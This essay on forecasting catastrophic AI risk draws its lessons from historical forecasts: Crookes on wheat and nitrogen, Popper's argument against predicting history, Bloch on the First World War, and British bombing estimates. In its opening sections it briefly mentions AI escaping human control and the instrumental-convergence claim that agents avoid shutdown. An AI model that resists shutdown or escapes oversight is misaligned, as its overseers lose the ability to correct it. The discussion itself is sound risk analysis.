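# Forecasting AI catastrophe when the decisive inventions have not been made

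## What a forecast can say about things not yet invented

Forecasts of AI catastrophe describe how artificial intelligence could cause death or disruption on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Developers and governments use them to decide which dangers to test for and which safeguards to fund. Most start from what AI systems and institutions can do today and reason forward. But the outcome may depend on an invention nobody has made yet, or on the sudden failure of an institution that everyone took for granted. Forecasters of famine and war faced this difficulty long before AI, and anyone can now compare their forecasts with what happened.

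In September 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned, in *Address of the President before the British Association*, that the wheat-eating nations were running out of land. He counted 371 million bread-eaters in 1871 and 516.5 million in 1898, and the yearly increase was growing. He estimated that if every wheat-growing country ploughed all its remaining suitable land, the extra 100 million acres would meet demand only until 1931. Fertilizing with sodium nitrate could postpone the shortage by raising the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre, but this would take another 12 million tons of nitrate a year. At that rate, Chile's deposits would last about four years, even on a generous estimate. Chemists would therefore have to learn to "fix" nitrogen from the air, turning the inert gas into compounds that plants can absorb. No existing process did this at a tolerable cost. Crookes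 favoured burning air with an electric current, using power from Niagara Falls.

Ten years later Fritz Haber patented a different method, in which nitrogen reacts with hydrogen over iron at high pressure and temperature, and Carl Bosch scaled it up for industry. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimates that by 2008 the resulting fertilizer was feeding 48% of humanity. Crookes was right about the problem and right that chemists would solve it, but he backed the wrong process. He also knew that gunpowder needed nitrates, and warned that scarcity might put an end to it, but did not mention that a country able to fix nitrogen could go on fighting under blockade. During the First World War a blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and Haber's ammonia kept its explosives factories running. Erisman thinks this may have prevented a swift Allied victory.

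### The terms

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) prefers the phrase "risk pathway modeling", because "threat" suggests an attacker and some AI risks have none. Many writers use "threat model" whether or not there is an attacker. In Chin's simplest example, an AI model has the knowledge to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, such a weapon is released, and mass casualties follow. Chin criticizes the wider literature for rarely setting out the steps that lead from what AI can do now to a catastrophe.

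The wheat forecast combines several kinds of reasoning. Its count of bread-eaters is an extrapolation, which extends a measured trend or ratio beyond the period of measurement. Its core is a structural argument, which is a forecast based on lasting incentives or constraints, without specifying a device, date or sequence of events. Wheat needs fixed nitrogen, the natural stock is finite and demand keeps rising, so somebody will have strong reasons to find another source. A well-known structural argument about AI is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. A detailed scenario gives a sequence of specific events, often with dates and actors. Crookes came close to one when he predicted that American wheat exports would dwindle away within a generation, that all spare land would be under cultivation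 by 1931, and that power from Niagara would be used to make nitrate.

Other terms are used to score a forecast after the event. The decisive factor is the invention, combination of techniques or institutional change without which the outcome would have been different. The hit rate is the share of forecast things that came true. An omission, or false negative, is something important that happened but that the forecast did not mention. The hit rate doesn't count omissions, so a forecaster can be right about every item listed and still miss the decisive factor. Capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards under a developer's policy or a law, have the same weakness, because somebody has to think of an ability before anyone can write a threshold for it.

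### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show that nobody can foresee the course of history at all. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* was historicism, by which he meant any theory that claims to predict human development from the laws or rhythms of the past; Marx was his chief example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism*, sets out the five steps of the argument from Popper's preface. In paraphrase:

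1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is possible.
5. Therefore historicism fails in its basic aim.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper's short defence of that step was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof and referred readers to a formal one. Its conclusion, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface, is that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

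A forecaster cannot fully predict an invention without describing it, and describing a truly new idea amounts to having it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, so the prediction can no longer come true.

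MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new concepts. Anyone who understands "bird" and "machine" can combine them into "flying machine", so people could write about aircraft long before they could build one. McDonough traces Popper's second step to a belief that the world is loose and disorderly at every level, more like a cloud than a clock. But MacIntyre held that the argument does not depend on chance in nature, because a fully deterministic computer would be just as unable to predict its own new concepts.

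MacIntyre's further argument is weaker. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can sort every formula of arithmetic into the provable and the unprovable. MacIntyre concluded from this that no program could pick out even some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's proof rules out only a procedure that works in every case, not a program that correctly identifies many theorems and gives no answer for the rest.

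### What the argument leaves open

Popper conceded that his argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists can say that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An article on Mises Wire, the online magazine of the Mises Institute, makes the related objection that we can know some things about the course of history without knowing all of it. The gap in Popper's argument is between the second step and the third. Knowledge influences some parts of history more than others, so the conclusion follows only for the parts that depend on the missing knowledge.

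In 1898, Crookes could not have described Haber's process without inventing it, but he could still argue that someone was likely to find a way to fix atmospheric nitrogen. Nitrogen was abundant, the reward was enormous, and chemists were already trying. He had also shown the Royal Society in 1892 that air would burn in a strong electric current and yield nitric acid. These were good reasons to expect success, but they did not make it certain, and Crookes warned that without fixation the wheat-eating peoples would decline.

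Crookes could also say that any solution, however it worked, had to yield about 12 million tons a year and undercut Chilean nitrate at £7 10s. a ton. He said "no one can predict" the details of the coming catastrophe, "but its general direction is obvious enough." A novice can likewise expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to name a single move in advance.

A forecaster can also rule things out, because physical limits apply even to devices that nobody has thought of. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to show that a plan exceeds them. Crookes assured the audience that Niagara alone could power the whole scheme. But by his own figure of 14,000 kilowatt-hours for each ton of nitrate, twelve million tons a year would need a continuous supply of about 19 gigawatts, more than three times the power in the river's entire drop between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario. Catching that mistake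 required no knowledge of future inventions. Plants in southern Norway later fixed nitrogen electrically, but early methods used far more energy than Haber's, which, as Erisman notes, was cheaper for that reason.

Thomas Malthus expected a growing population to outstrip a limited food supply, causing mass starvation. McDonough uses this forecast to illustrate Popper's third step, since it failed because Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food. A century later, Crookes extrapolated much the same pressure, but he treated farming knowledge as something that could change, said which change would matter most, and predicted famine only if that change did not come. He still hedged. In an 1899 preface, reprinted in *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917), he invited critics to stone him as a false prophet if "the Unforeseen" proved him wrong.

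### Three kinds of surprise

"The unforeseen" covers at least three different things, and Popper's argument applies fully to only one of them.

The wheel is an example of a new device that depended on a new idea. Before anyone has such an idea, a forecaster can describe the need for the device, its likely effect and the physical limits on it, but not how it will work.

A forecaster could describe a new combination of known devices before anyone builds it. Germany's wartime supply of nitric acid, the starting point for explosives, was partly an example, since one process made ammonia and another turned it into nitric acid. Lord Rhondda, introducing the 1917 edition of Crookes's book, credited the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald with having worked on this before the war, in expectation of a blockade. Forecasters usually miss such combinations because there are so many possibilities. A hundred known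 techniques make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, nearly all of them useless, and nothing marks out the few that matter.

The remaining kind of surprise occurs when an institution fails or starts to behave differently, which requires no new technique. The extreme case is institutional collapse, the rapid failure of a government, army, company or rule that a forecast had treated as fixed. Milder changes can also upset a forecast. MacIntyre describes a simulation of the Vietnam War that Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell built in 1968, using generalizations from the Anglo-German naval race before 1914. It relied on official American statistics, which the military was falsifying, and the Tet offensive, a wave of surprise attacks across South Vietnam, proved its predictions wrong. The offensive involved no new science, only a decision that the attackers had every reason to hide. MacIntyre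 lists such causes separately from invention: people can't predict decisions they have yet to make, opponents deceive each other, and accidents intervene. Rhondda had agreed in 1915 to pay for the new edition of Crookes's book. By 1917 he was Britain's Food Controller, a post that he wrote probably nobody could have foreseen when work on the revision began.

Institutions also read forecasts and may act on them. McDonough points out that Marx's account of how capitalism would break down showed capitalists what they needed to fix. Crookes called his speech a warning rather than a prophecy, and hoped chemists would act on it. This makes forecasts hard to score, because a warning that people heed can look just like a failed forecast.

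### The arithmetic of detail

Detailed scenarios have a weakness that has nothing to do with invention. Each added detail is one more thing that can turn out false. The probability that a whole sequence happens is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. With ten steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, that comes to

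0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A forecaster who is 90% confident in each of ten steps, given the earlier ones, should expect the full story to fail about two times in three. With twenty such steps, the chance that the full story is right falls to 12%. A scenario such as AI 2027, which follows an imagined AI company month by month, contains many more steps.

The calculation correctly gives the probability of that exact sequence, but often the question is how likely the outcome is, and some steps have substitutes. Suppose that whenever one of the ten steps fails, another development does the same job half the time. The probability of getting past each step is then 95%, and the chance of the outcome rises from 35% to about 60%. The electric process was replaceable in this way, since cheap fertilizer arrived without it.

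Whole routes can also have substitutes. Suppose ten scenarios end in the same catastrophe and each is only 5% likely. The probability of the catastrophe is 50% if no two scenarios can happen together, about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if they are independent, and 5% if they all depend on one hidden condition and come true together or not at all. So the low probability of a single scenario does not refute a writer who offers it as one route among many. The writer still has to show that the other routes exist, that each has a real chance, and that they don't all fail for the same reason. The total also excludes routes that nobody has imagined, so it may be too low.

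Structural arguments avoid the long multiplication by leaving out the steps, but this makes them less informative. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Nicholas Rescher (2012) argues that much future knowledge must remain inscrutable to people today, and that a forecast is safer the less it specifies. One can be completely certain that a tree is between an inch and a hundred yards tall, but learn very little from it. A vague forecast is also easy to rescue afterwards, which was Popper's complaint about Marxists who explained away a revolution in Russia, where their theory had not predicted one. Crookes did better in the structural part of his wheat forecast, because he named an outcome that could have proved him wrong: the world continuing for decades to feed its growing number of bread-eaters on wheat without any artificial source of nitrogen.

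## Bloch's forecast of the First World War

In 1898, the year of Crookes's wheat speech, the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch published a six-volume study in St Petersburg arguing that a great European war could no longer produce a winner. Bloch, whose first name also appears as Ivan or Jean, came from a poor Jewish family in Russian-ruled Poland, started work in a Warsaw bank at fourteen and made a fortune building railways. Eurozine's *Overcoming war* traces his interest in the subject to the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, when he ran railway transport for the army and decided that its officers did not understand how industry had changed warfare. Pieczewski (2016), in *John Bloch's The Future of War*, adds that Bloch was later prompted by the army's plans for protecting Warsaw, which he had asked to see on behalf of the city's merchants. He found nothing in them about feeding, treating or evacuating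 its people.

English readers mostly knew the argument from an 1899 abridgment of the last volume, which opens with a long conversation between Bloch and the journalist W. T. Stead.

### From the rifle to revolution

Bloch's argument begins with the infantry rifle. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, he told Stead that a soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. The new bullets flew almost flat, so they could hit anyone standing in the first 660 yards, where older ones had mostly passed overhead. Smokeless powder hid the man who fired them. Soldiers would therefore have to dig trenches to survive. A soldier firing from a trench shows only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, while an attacker exposes his whole body. Between two entrenched armies there would be a strip a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross. Bloch took this picture from a French captain,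 Nigote, whose imagined battle ends with half the men down and neither side victorious.

If no battle can settle a war, the war becomes a siege of whole countries. Moltke, the general who had beaten France in 1870, thought the next war would last at least two years. Bloch calculated that keeping one soldier in the field cost about eight shillings a day, so ten million would cost £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year. All Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost £1.25 billion. The armies would also take over the railways and call up farm workers. Even in peacetime, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days of 1895 without imported wheat. Bloch expected hungry industrial cities, already full of socialists, to turn on their governments. In the closing chapter of *Is War Now Impossible?*, he asked whether soldiers who had lost most of their officers would agree to give up their weapons.

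### Where the numbers came from

Bloch had no military training and borrowed his figures from officers. His most famous figure is that 100 men in a trench could disable 336 of 400 attackers crossing 300 yards. He gave Stead no source for it. In the first chapter, Bloch used statistics from the Russian general Skugarevski to calculate that, of 400 men starting 225 paces from a trench held by 100, only 74 would remain for the bayonet charge. That is a loss of 326, so one of the two figures may be a slip. Some unnamed French statisticians thought attackers needed eight men for each defender to arrive with equal numbers, which means that each defender would disable seven attackers, compared with about three on Skugarevski's figures.

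Field evidence was scarce. Professor Gebler, a small-arms specialist, had rated the modern French rifle 4.3 times as effective as the German rifle of 1871. But Bloch reported that in Chile's then-recent civil war, companies with modern rifles disabled 82 men each and companies with old rifles 34, a ratio of only 2.4.

His artillery figures are weaker. Using data from the Prussian general Rohne, he estimated that 10,000 men advancing 2,200 yards would face 275,000 bullets and shell fragments, of which 10,330 would hit. He concluded that every man might be struck. But some men would be hit more than once, and if the hits fell at random, about 36% of the men (e^−1.033) would not be hit at all.

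In a later chapter of *Is War Now Impossible?*, Bloch took a French gun of 1891 to be twenty times as effective as one of 1870. France had also gone from 780 guns to 4,512, so he multiplied the two increases and concluded that its artillery was 116 times as powerful. Elsewhere he had cited the French artillery expert Langlois, who put the increase per gun at only twelve to fifteen times. Artillery had caused losses of 9% in 1870, so guns twenty times as effective would cause losses of 180%. Bloch admitted that such results were absurd, but he attributed this to the weapons rather than to his reasoning. The extrapolation was at fault because it assumed that men would present the same targets as in 1870, although Bloch himself argued that they would dig in.

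### The score

Bloch was right about trenches on the Western Front. By the first winter they ran from the Vosges mountains to the English Channel (Herrmann, 2016, *The Great War*). The British, French and German armies lost about 1.09 million men killed, wounded, missing or captured in the five-month battle of the Somme in 1916, and the front moved a few miles. Bloch had expected the same deadlock on every frontier, but in the east, where fewer men held a much longer line, armies advanced hundreds of miles.

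Bloch was also right that the armies would be huge. He expected the five main continental powers to field about 10.5 million men, and Germany alone called up at least that many over the four years. But he doubted that anyone could feed or command such numbers, and the armies did not collapse as he predicted. He also counted Italy on Germany's side, in line with its treaty, but Italy joined the Allies in 1915.

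Economic exhaustion came much later than Bloch implied. He doubted that even the richest country could afford a single year of war. He foresaw that governments would print money and that prices would soar, but he thought printing money could only help temporarily. He underestimated how far a state could reorganize itself by rationing food, directing industry and bringing women into the factories.

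Bloch had ruled out a decision by fighting and expected famine to be the final arbiter. The order of events in Germany counts against him. Allied armies drove the Germans back from August 1918, their commanders called for an armistice at the end of September, and revolution followed in November. An army in retreat whose commanders want terms has lost, even if hunger helped bring it to that point, though Herrmann sees neither defeat nor victory in this outcome. Hunger did badly weaken Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the British strategist J. F. C. Fuller later agreed with Bloch that famine had decided the war.

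Bloch's most striking success was forecasting revolutions, though he was only partly right. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 and the German and Austrian ones in 1918, but Britain and France kept their governments, whereas Bloch had said that even the victor's society would break up. He also misjudged which country was weakest. He told Stead that Russia could perhaps face a war better than any other country, because it grew more food than it ate, but Russia fell first. Eurozine nevertheless credits him with foreseeing economic collapse in Russia first and foremost. Petrograd ran short of bread in early 1917 while the countryside still had grain, partly because the overloaded railways delivered too little of it. Bloch had described exactly this danger, naming both Russia and Germany, a few pages before his remark about Russia's food supply, but he did not follow through its implications.

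Several smaller forecasts are also easy to check.

| Bloch's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The bayonet is out of date | Right. Bayonets caused very few of the wounds |
| Opposing guns will destroy each other, leaving the battle to the rifle | Wrong. Artillery became the biggest killer |
| Most officers will be dead within weeks, and armies will become mobs | Half right. Officers died at a higher rate than their men, but armies replaced them |
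| The wounded will get practically no care | Mostly wrong. Many lay for days between the lines, but armies treated millions |
| War will not start until the harvest is in | Wrong by a few weeks. It began with crops still in the fields |
| States will struggle to raise loans | Wrong for most of the war |

### The inventions he missed

Bloch's argument left out poison gas, though diplomats had foreseen it. The Hague peace conference of 1899, which Bloch helped inspire and took an active part in, agreed to ban it. Herrmann notes that both sides ignored the ban. The first large German gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915, opened a gap in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it, and soon both sides had masks. Gas made the trenches more horrible but gave neither side a lasting advantage, so it did not end the stalemate or overturn Bloch's argument.

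Bloch expected commanders to watch the enemy from balloons, but aeroplanes did this much better. For most of the war they probably prolonged the stalemate, since an attacker could no longer gather men and guns unseen. By 1918 they were also helping Allied gunners find their targets. The bombing of cities was too light to be decisive, though it shaped British forecasts for the next twenty years.

*The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, in History Today, notes that Bloch did not foresee indirect fire, in which heavy guns shoot from out of sight at targets the gunners cannot see. This omission is less famous but did more harm to his argument. He had borrowed Rohne's estimate that 100 sharpshooters could silence a battery from 880 yards in 2.4 minutes, but they could not hit a battery behind a hill. At first indirect fire deepened the deadlock, because long bombardments warned the defenders and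 churned up the ground that the attackers had to cross. By 1918 gunners could hit unseen targets without first firing trial shots, and could force the defenders to stay under cover while the infantry advanced. The article concludes that the omission made little difference to Bloch's predictions, which is true of the first three years of the war but not of the last few months.

The British first sent tanks into battle in September 1916. They could crush barbed wire and cross trenches, but many broke down. In 1918 they helped end the war, alongside better artillery and the arrival of American troops. By then the stalemate Bloch had forecast had lasted more than three years, so tanks did not overturn his forecast of this war. But they limited how long his argument would hold. In 1940 German tanks and aircraft helped defeat France in six weeks.

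Synthetic nitrates helped Bloch's forecast come true. Stead objected that armies firing so fast would run out of ammunition and go back to the bayonet. Bloch answered that "of powder and shot there is always plenty." But the main armies ran short of shells within months, and Germany could keep making them only because of Haber's ammonia. Bloch had assumed that ammunition would last, and an invention he did not foresee made the assumption true. It prolonged the stalemate and may well have been the decisive factor in how long the war lasted.

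The forecast held up despite most of these surprises because it depended only on attackers gaining no lasting advantage over men in trenches, not on any particular weapon. Each side quickly copied or countered what the other invented, and for more than three years no combination of new devices broke the deadlock.

### What soldiers said

Bloch told Stead that a council of experts under the Russian war minister had found some mistakes in the study but wanted every staff officer to have it. The main dispute was over the bayonet, which General Dragomirov still thought would decide battles. According to Eurozine, the Russian military press denounced Bloch as an upstart and a converted Jew.

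In June 1901 Bloch put his case to British officers, some of them just back from the Boer War, at the Royal United Service Institution in London. History Today describes the debate, which took three meetings. Bloch said the Boers had lost only 179 men in their trenches at Paardeberg, while the British had lost 1,500 on Spion Kop, where the ground was too rocky to dig. Colonel Downing of the artillery replied that guns could support an attack without killing many defenders, as long as they stopped the defenders from shooting. Major General Maurice, who was chairing, said that to "shut up men like rats in a hole" was as good as killing them. Colonel Graves expected a great future for cavalry, and another general complained of "namby-pamby" humanitarianism.

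Some of these answers were reasonable. The Boers at Paardeberg had beaten off a frontal assault and then surrendered, as Maurice's remark would lead one to expect. Downing's idea was sound and eventually worked, though in 1901 nobody had the methods to carry it out against deep trenches. Bloch replied that armies in Europe would have no way round the enemy, because continuous fortifications would cover the frontiers. This was the crucial point, and the war in South Africa could not settle it because small armies had fought there in open country. The case for cavalry was much weaker. Brigadier General Bethune still told the Institution of his "predilection for the lance" in 1906, when there was already ample evidence about modern rifles.

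People on both sides of the argument over frontal attacks cited the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Captain Nash wrote in the artillery's journal that Japanese frontal attacks had always succeeded. Basil Liddell Hart, looking back after 1918, thought the war had shown that such attacks were hopeless, and argued that larger armies in a smaller space were bound to end up in continuous trenches. Officers in 1906 could fairly conclude that an attacker willing to accept terrible losses might still win, but they were less justified in assuming that this would hold on a much more crowded front.

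The most perceptive reply came from the Berlin military historian Hans Delbrück in 1899. He called Bloch's work amateurish and wrongly dismissed most of its economics. But, as Herrmann reports, Delbrück also argued that even if Bloch had shown great battles to be futile, he had not shown that war was futile, because states could return to the older strategy of gradually wearing each other down.

### Why governments fought anyway

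Bloch sometimes used "impossible" to mean that no army could win a decisive victory, and sometimes to mean that governments would not fight. When Stead pressed him, Bloch settled on "impossible, except at the price of suicide", and later added that no nation willingly commits suicide. This argument rules out war only if governments know that war would ruin them and would accept any alternative to it. The historian Correlli Barnett, quoted in History Today, found that almost all pre-war thinkers expected a short war, decided in the first great battles. Self-interest, which Bloch relied on to prevent war, could lead a government to fight if it expected to win quickly. Even a government that feared a long war might fight if it thought that waiting would leave its rivals stronger.

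Bloch was largely right about what the war would be like, but wrong that governments would therefore avoid it. He based his forecast of the fighting on rifles, trenches and food supplies, which he had studied for years. Whether governments would avoid war depended on what a few rulers would believe and fear in a crisis, and on this he contradicted himself. He warned in his preface that the ruinous cost of war was no guarantee against a sudden outbreak, but in the last chapter of *Is War Now Impossible?* he went through Europe's quarrels and judged that none was likely to cause a great war.

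Bloch also had evidence that governments might not want to know the effects of war. He told Stead that a French minister named Burdeau had once appointed a committee of economists to find out how the French would get their bread in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the inquiry stopped almost as soon as it had begun.

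## British forecasts of bombing, 1922 to 1941

Between the world wars, British officials had to decide how many hospital beds, ambulances and coffins the next war would require. They multiplied the weight of bombs an enemy could drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. Richard Titmuss later went through the government's files for *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), part of the official history of the Second World War. The book's opening chapter, *The Expected Attack*, traces both numbers to a few German raids.

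### Fifty casualties a ton

German raiders dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain during the First World War and killed or injured 4,820 people, or 16 per ton. The rate was much higher in crowded London, at 121 per ton in two daylight raids and 52 per ton in 16 night raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton for dense cities and assumed that a third of them would die.

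Titmuss challenges this figure in his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The night raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff divided the total by 21 tons of bombs. The history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the ratio to 44 casualties per ton. The casualties also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. They were victims of the raids, but their number had little to do with the weight of bombs. Excluding them lowers the ratio to 38. A single disaster at a printing works accounted for 123 of the remaining casualties.

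The planners also assumed that the number of casualties per ton would stay constant however long the bombing went on. After a few days of heavy raids, many Londoners would be dead, in hospital or in the country, so each further ton would hit fewer people. Bloch had made much the same mistake with his artillery figures.

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs came from. In 1938 the Home Office raised it to 72, because 42 tons dropped on Barcelona that March had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later the department received figures for almost all of the Spanish Civil War, which showed that 730 tons had fallen on the city and caused 17.2 casualties per ton. British cities later suffered casualties at about this rate. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who needed the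 new figure saw it.

### From three tons to 3,500

The heaviest German raid on London in the First World War dropped about three tons of bombs. The estimates for the next war grew as follows.

| Year | Weight of bombs expected |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first weeks |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day |
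| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

The 1937 figure started from an expected German force of 1,710 bombers, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. The Air Staff subtracted a third for aircraft Germany would send against France, and more for weather, accidents and British defences.

The same year, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet, considered how much compensation the state might owe victims. It assumed sixty days of bombing, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. At fifty casualties per ton of bombs, 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day. The Home Office expected mass burials in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

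### The forecast against the raids

About 71,000 metric tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom during the war. At fifty casualties a ton, they would have caused 3.55 million casualties, including almost 1.2 million deaths. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the civilian casualties at about 295,000: 60,000 killed, 86,000 seriously injured and 149,000 slightly injured. The ratio gives about twelve times as many casualties and twenty times as many deaths as occurred.

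This comparison is a little unfair to the planners because both totals include the flying bombs and rockets of 1944–45, which they were not trying to forecast. Titmuss's appendix *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* attributes 6,602 tons to these weapons, leaving 64,393 tons from aircraft. (The appendix prints 64,993, but its yearly figures add up to 64,393.) HyperWar Foundation's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, a transcript of an official table, gives 51,509 deaths from aircraft bombs. That is 0.8 deaths per ton, compared with the nearly 17 that the Air Staff had expected.

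The location of the bombs matters more, because the Air Staff meant the ratio for crowded cities and many bombs fell on small towns and open country. London in 1940 and 1941 is a better test. The appendix *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* records about 93,000 people killed or injured there in those two years, when 8,200 tons fell, or 11 casualties a ton. Titmuss gives 15 to 20 for large cities at night, probably because he counted only high explosive, whereas the 8,200 tons include incendiaries. For crowded cities, therefore, the ratio was between two and a half and four and a half times too high.

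The tonnage forecast was wrong mainly about how quickly the bombs would fall. The planners expected 36,000 tons in sixty days, but 34,870 tons fell in the whole of 1940. Aircraft dropped less on London in the entire war than the planners had expected in the first fortnight. The collapse of France in June 1940 had given Germany much closer airfields and freed the bombers that the Air Staff had subtracted from their estimate. This should have made the forecast too low, but it was still far too high because British planners had greatly overestimated the German air force.

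It is uncertain how much of the total error came from the forecast of tonnage and how much from the forecast of casualties per ton. For seven heavy raids, the Germans claimed to have dropped 2.7 times the tonnage that the British estimated. If the Germans were right, the planners were closer on tonnage but even further off on casualties per ton, because the same number of casualties came from more bombs.

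The government had expected bombs to destroy houses on a large scale, but had hardly considered where the survivors would go. A ton of high explosive on a large city drove about 115 people from their homes, 35 of them permanently. For every civilian killed, 35 people lost the use of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been displaced in this way. The government had also enormously overestimated deaths, so the authorities had a surplus of burial forms while they were short of places for homeless people to sleep.

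### The panic that did not come

The prediction of mass panic had even less evidence behind it. Titmuss read thousands of official papers and found almost no sign that it rested on anything but instinct. Some planners cited the winter of 1917–18, when as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in Underground stations in one night, but taking shelter during an air raid is weak evidence of panic.

In 1931 a committee suggested a police cordon round London to prevent a stampede. Winston Churchill told Parliament in 1934 that three or four million people would flee the capital, and by 1938 the Commissioner of Police was asking for some 17,000 regular troops to control crowds. In October 1938 eighteen mental health specialists warned that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculates that this would have meant three to four million psychiatric cases in six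 months. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona provided some evidence against the specialists' forecast when he reported no marked increase in acute mental illness during the Spanish Civil War.

*Argument of Strain*, by Titmuss, reports that fewer people with neurotic illnesses went to hospitals and clinics once the raids came than before. In a study of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids, and at least a third of those patients had a history of psychiatric trouble. Greater London's civilian population fell by 12% in the year of the heaviest bombing, compared with 17% around the outbreak of war, before any bombs fell. In some cities thousands of people walked into the country every evening to sleep, which worried the government, but unless their houses were badly damaged they missed no more work than people who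 stayed at home.

The medical evidence that few civilians broke down is weaker than it looks. Suicides among women fell by about a fifth, but suicide rates had also fallen during the First World War, even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Croft (2016), a thesis on wartime psychiatry, finds that doctors disagreed about how common civilian neurosis was, and argues that official policy helped to create the story that few people broke down. Some people may have suffered without seeing a doctor. But four million people did not flee London, which would have been obvious without medical evidence.

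### Baldwin's argument

Stanley Baldwin, leader of the Conservative Party and a senior minister, made the best-known forecast of the period on 10 November 1932, when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". The forecast contained no casualty figures. *The bomber will always get through* (1932) bases the claim on the size of the sky. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to guard tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air. Baldwin asked the House to imagine a hundred cubic miles filled with cloud and fog, and to work out how many fighters it would take to catch a few aircraft passing through. He concluded that the only defence was to bomb the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy could bomb Britain's.

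The sum is easy to do roughly. Suppose that a fighter flies at 200 miles an hour and its pilot can spot a bomber a quarter of a mile away in any direction. In an hour the pilot searches

π × 0.25² × 200 ≈ 39 cubic miles.

A bomber flying at 150 miles an hour takes two minutes to cross a block of air five miles long, five miles wide and four miles high. In that time, one fighter pilot can search 1.3 of the block's 100 cubic miles, so his chance of intercepting the bomber is about 1 in 75. To have an even chance of an interception over one town, the defenders would need more than fifty fighters already in the air. The odds would be far worse in cloud.

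This structural argument works only if defenders could not locate the bombers in time to send fighters to the right place, a premise Baldwin did not state. If someone on the ground could keep telling the pilot which four cubic miles held the bomber, the same fighter's chance would rise from 1 in 75 to about 1 in 3.

In 1932 the premise was close to true. An introduction to the speech, *The Air Threat*, judges that Baldwin was right at the time, and notes that supporters of strategic bombing borrowed his line although he was speaking in a debate about disarmament. But Baldwin exaggerated when he said that no expert in Europe would disagree. Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain* shows that RAF officers had argued about this since the early 1920s. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of that decade, had made the same point about the size of the sky as early as 1916. He wanted only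 a token force of fighters, but other officers overruled him.

### Radar and the Dowding system

Before radar, Britain's air defenders tried to detect aircraft by listening for their engines. Penley's *Early Radar History* reports that a passing milk cart ruined a demonstration for Air Marshal Hugh Dowding on Romney Marsh. A. P. Rowe, a scientist at the Air Ministry, then read the ministry's files on air defence and wrote to his director. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* quotes his warning that Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years unless science found a new way to help. Rowe was as gloomy as Baldwin, but he stated the condition on which his forecast depended, as Crookes had in his forecast about nitrogen.

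The ministry responded by setting up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard. According to the Royal Society's *Tracking radar* (2019), one of the committee's first questions was whether radio waves could serve as a "death ray". It asked Robert Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins, who worked on radio. A death ray would have needed far too much power, but Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing radio reception in 1931–32. The two men wrote a memorandum on detecting aircraft, which Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* dates to 12 February 1935. A £10,000 grant depended on a test, which succeeded later that month. The test used a BBC transmitter and a Heyford bomber, as the university's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes.

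When Baldwin spoke in 1932, a Post Office report already contained a clue to radar, the invention that would undo his argument. Radar was a new combination of familiar parts, which Watson-Watt described as an "extension of known means". Hardly anybody thought of it in 1932, though a well-informed person could have.

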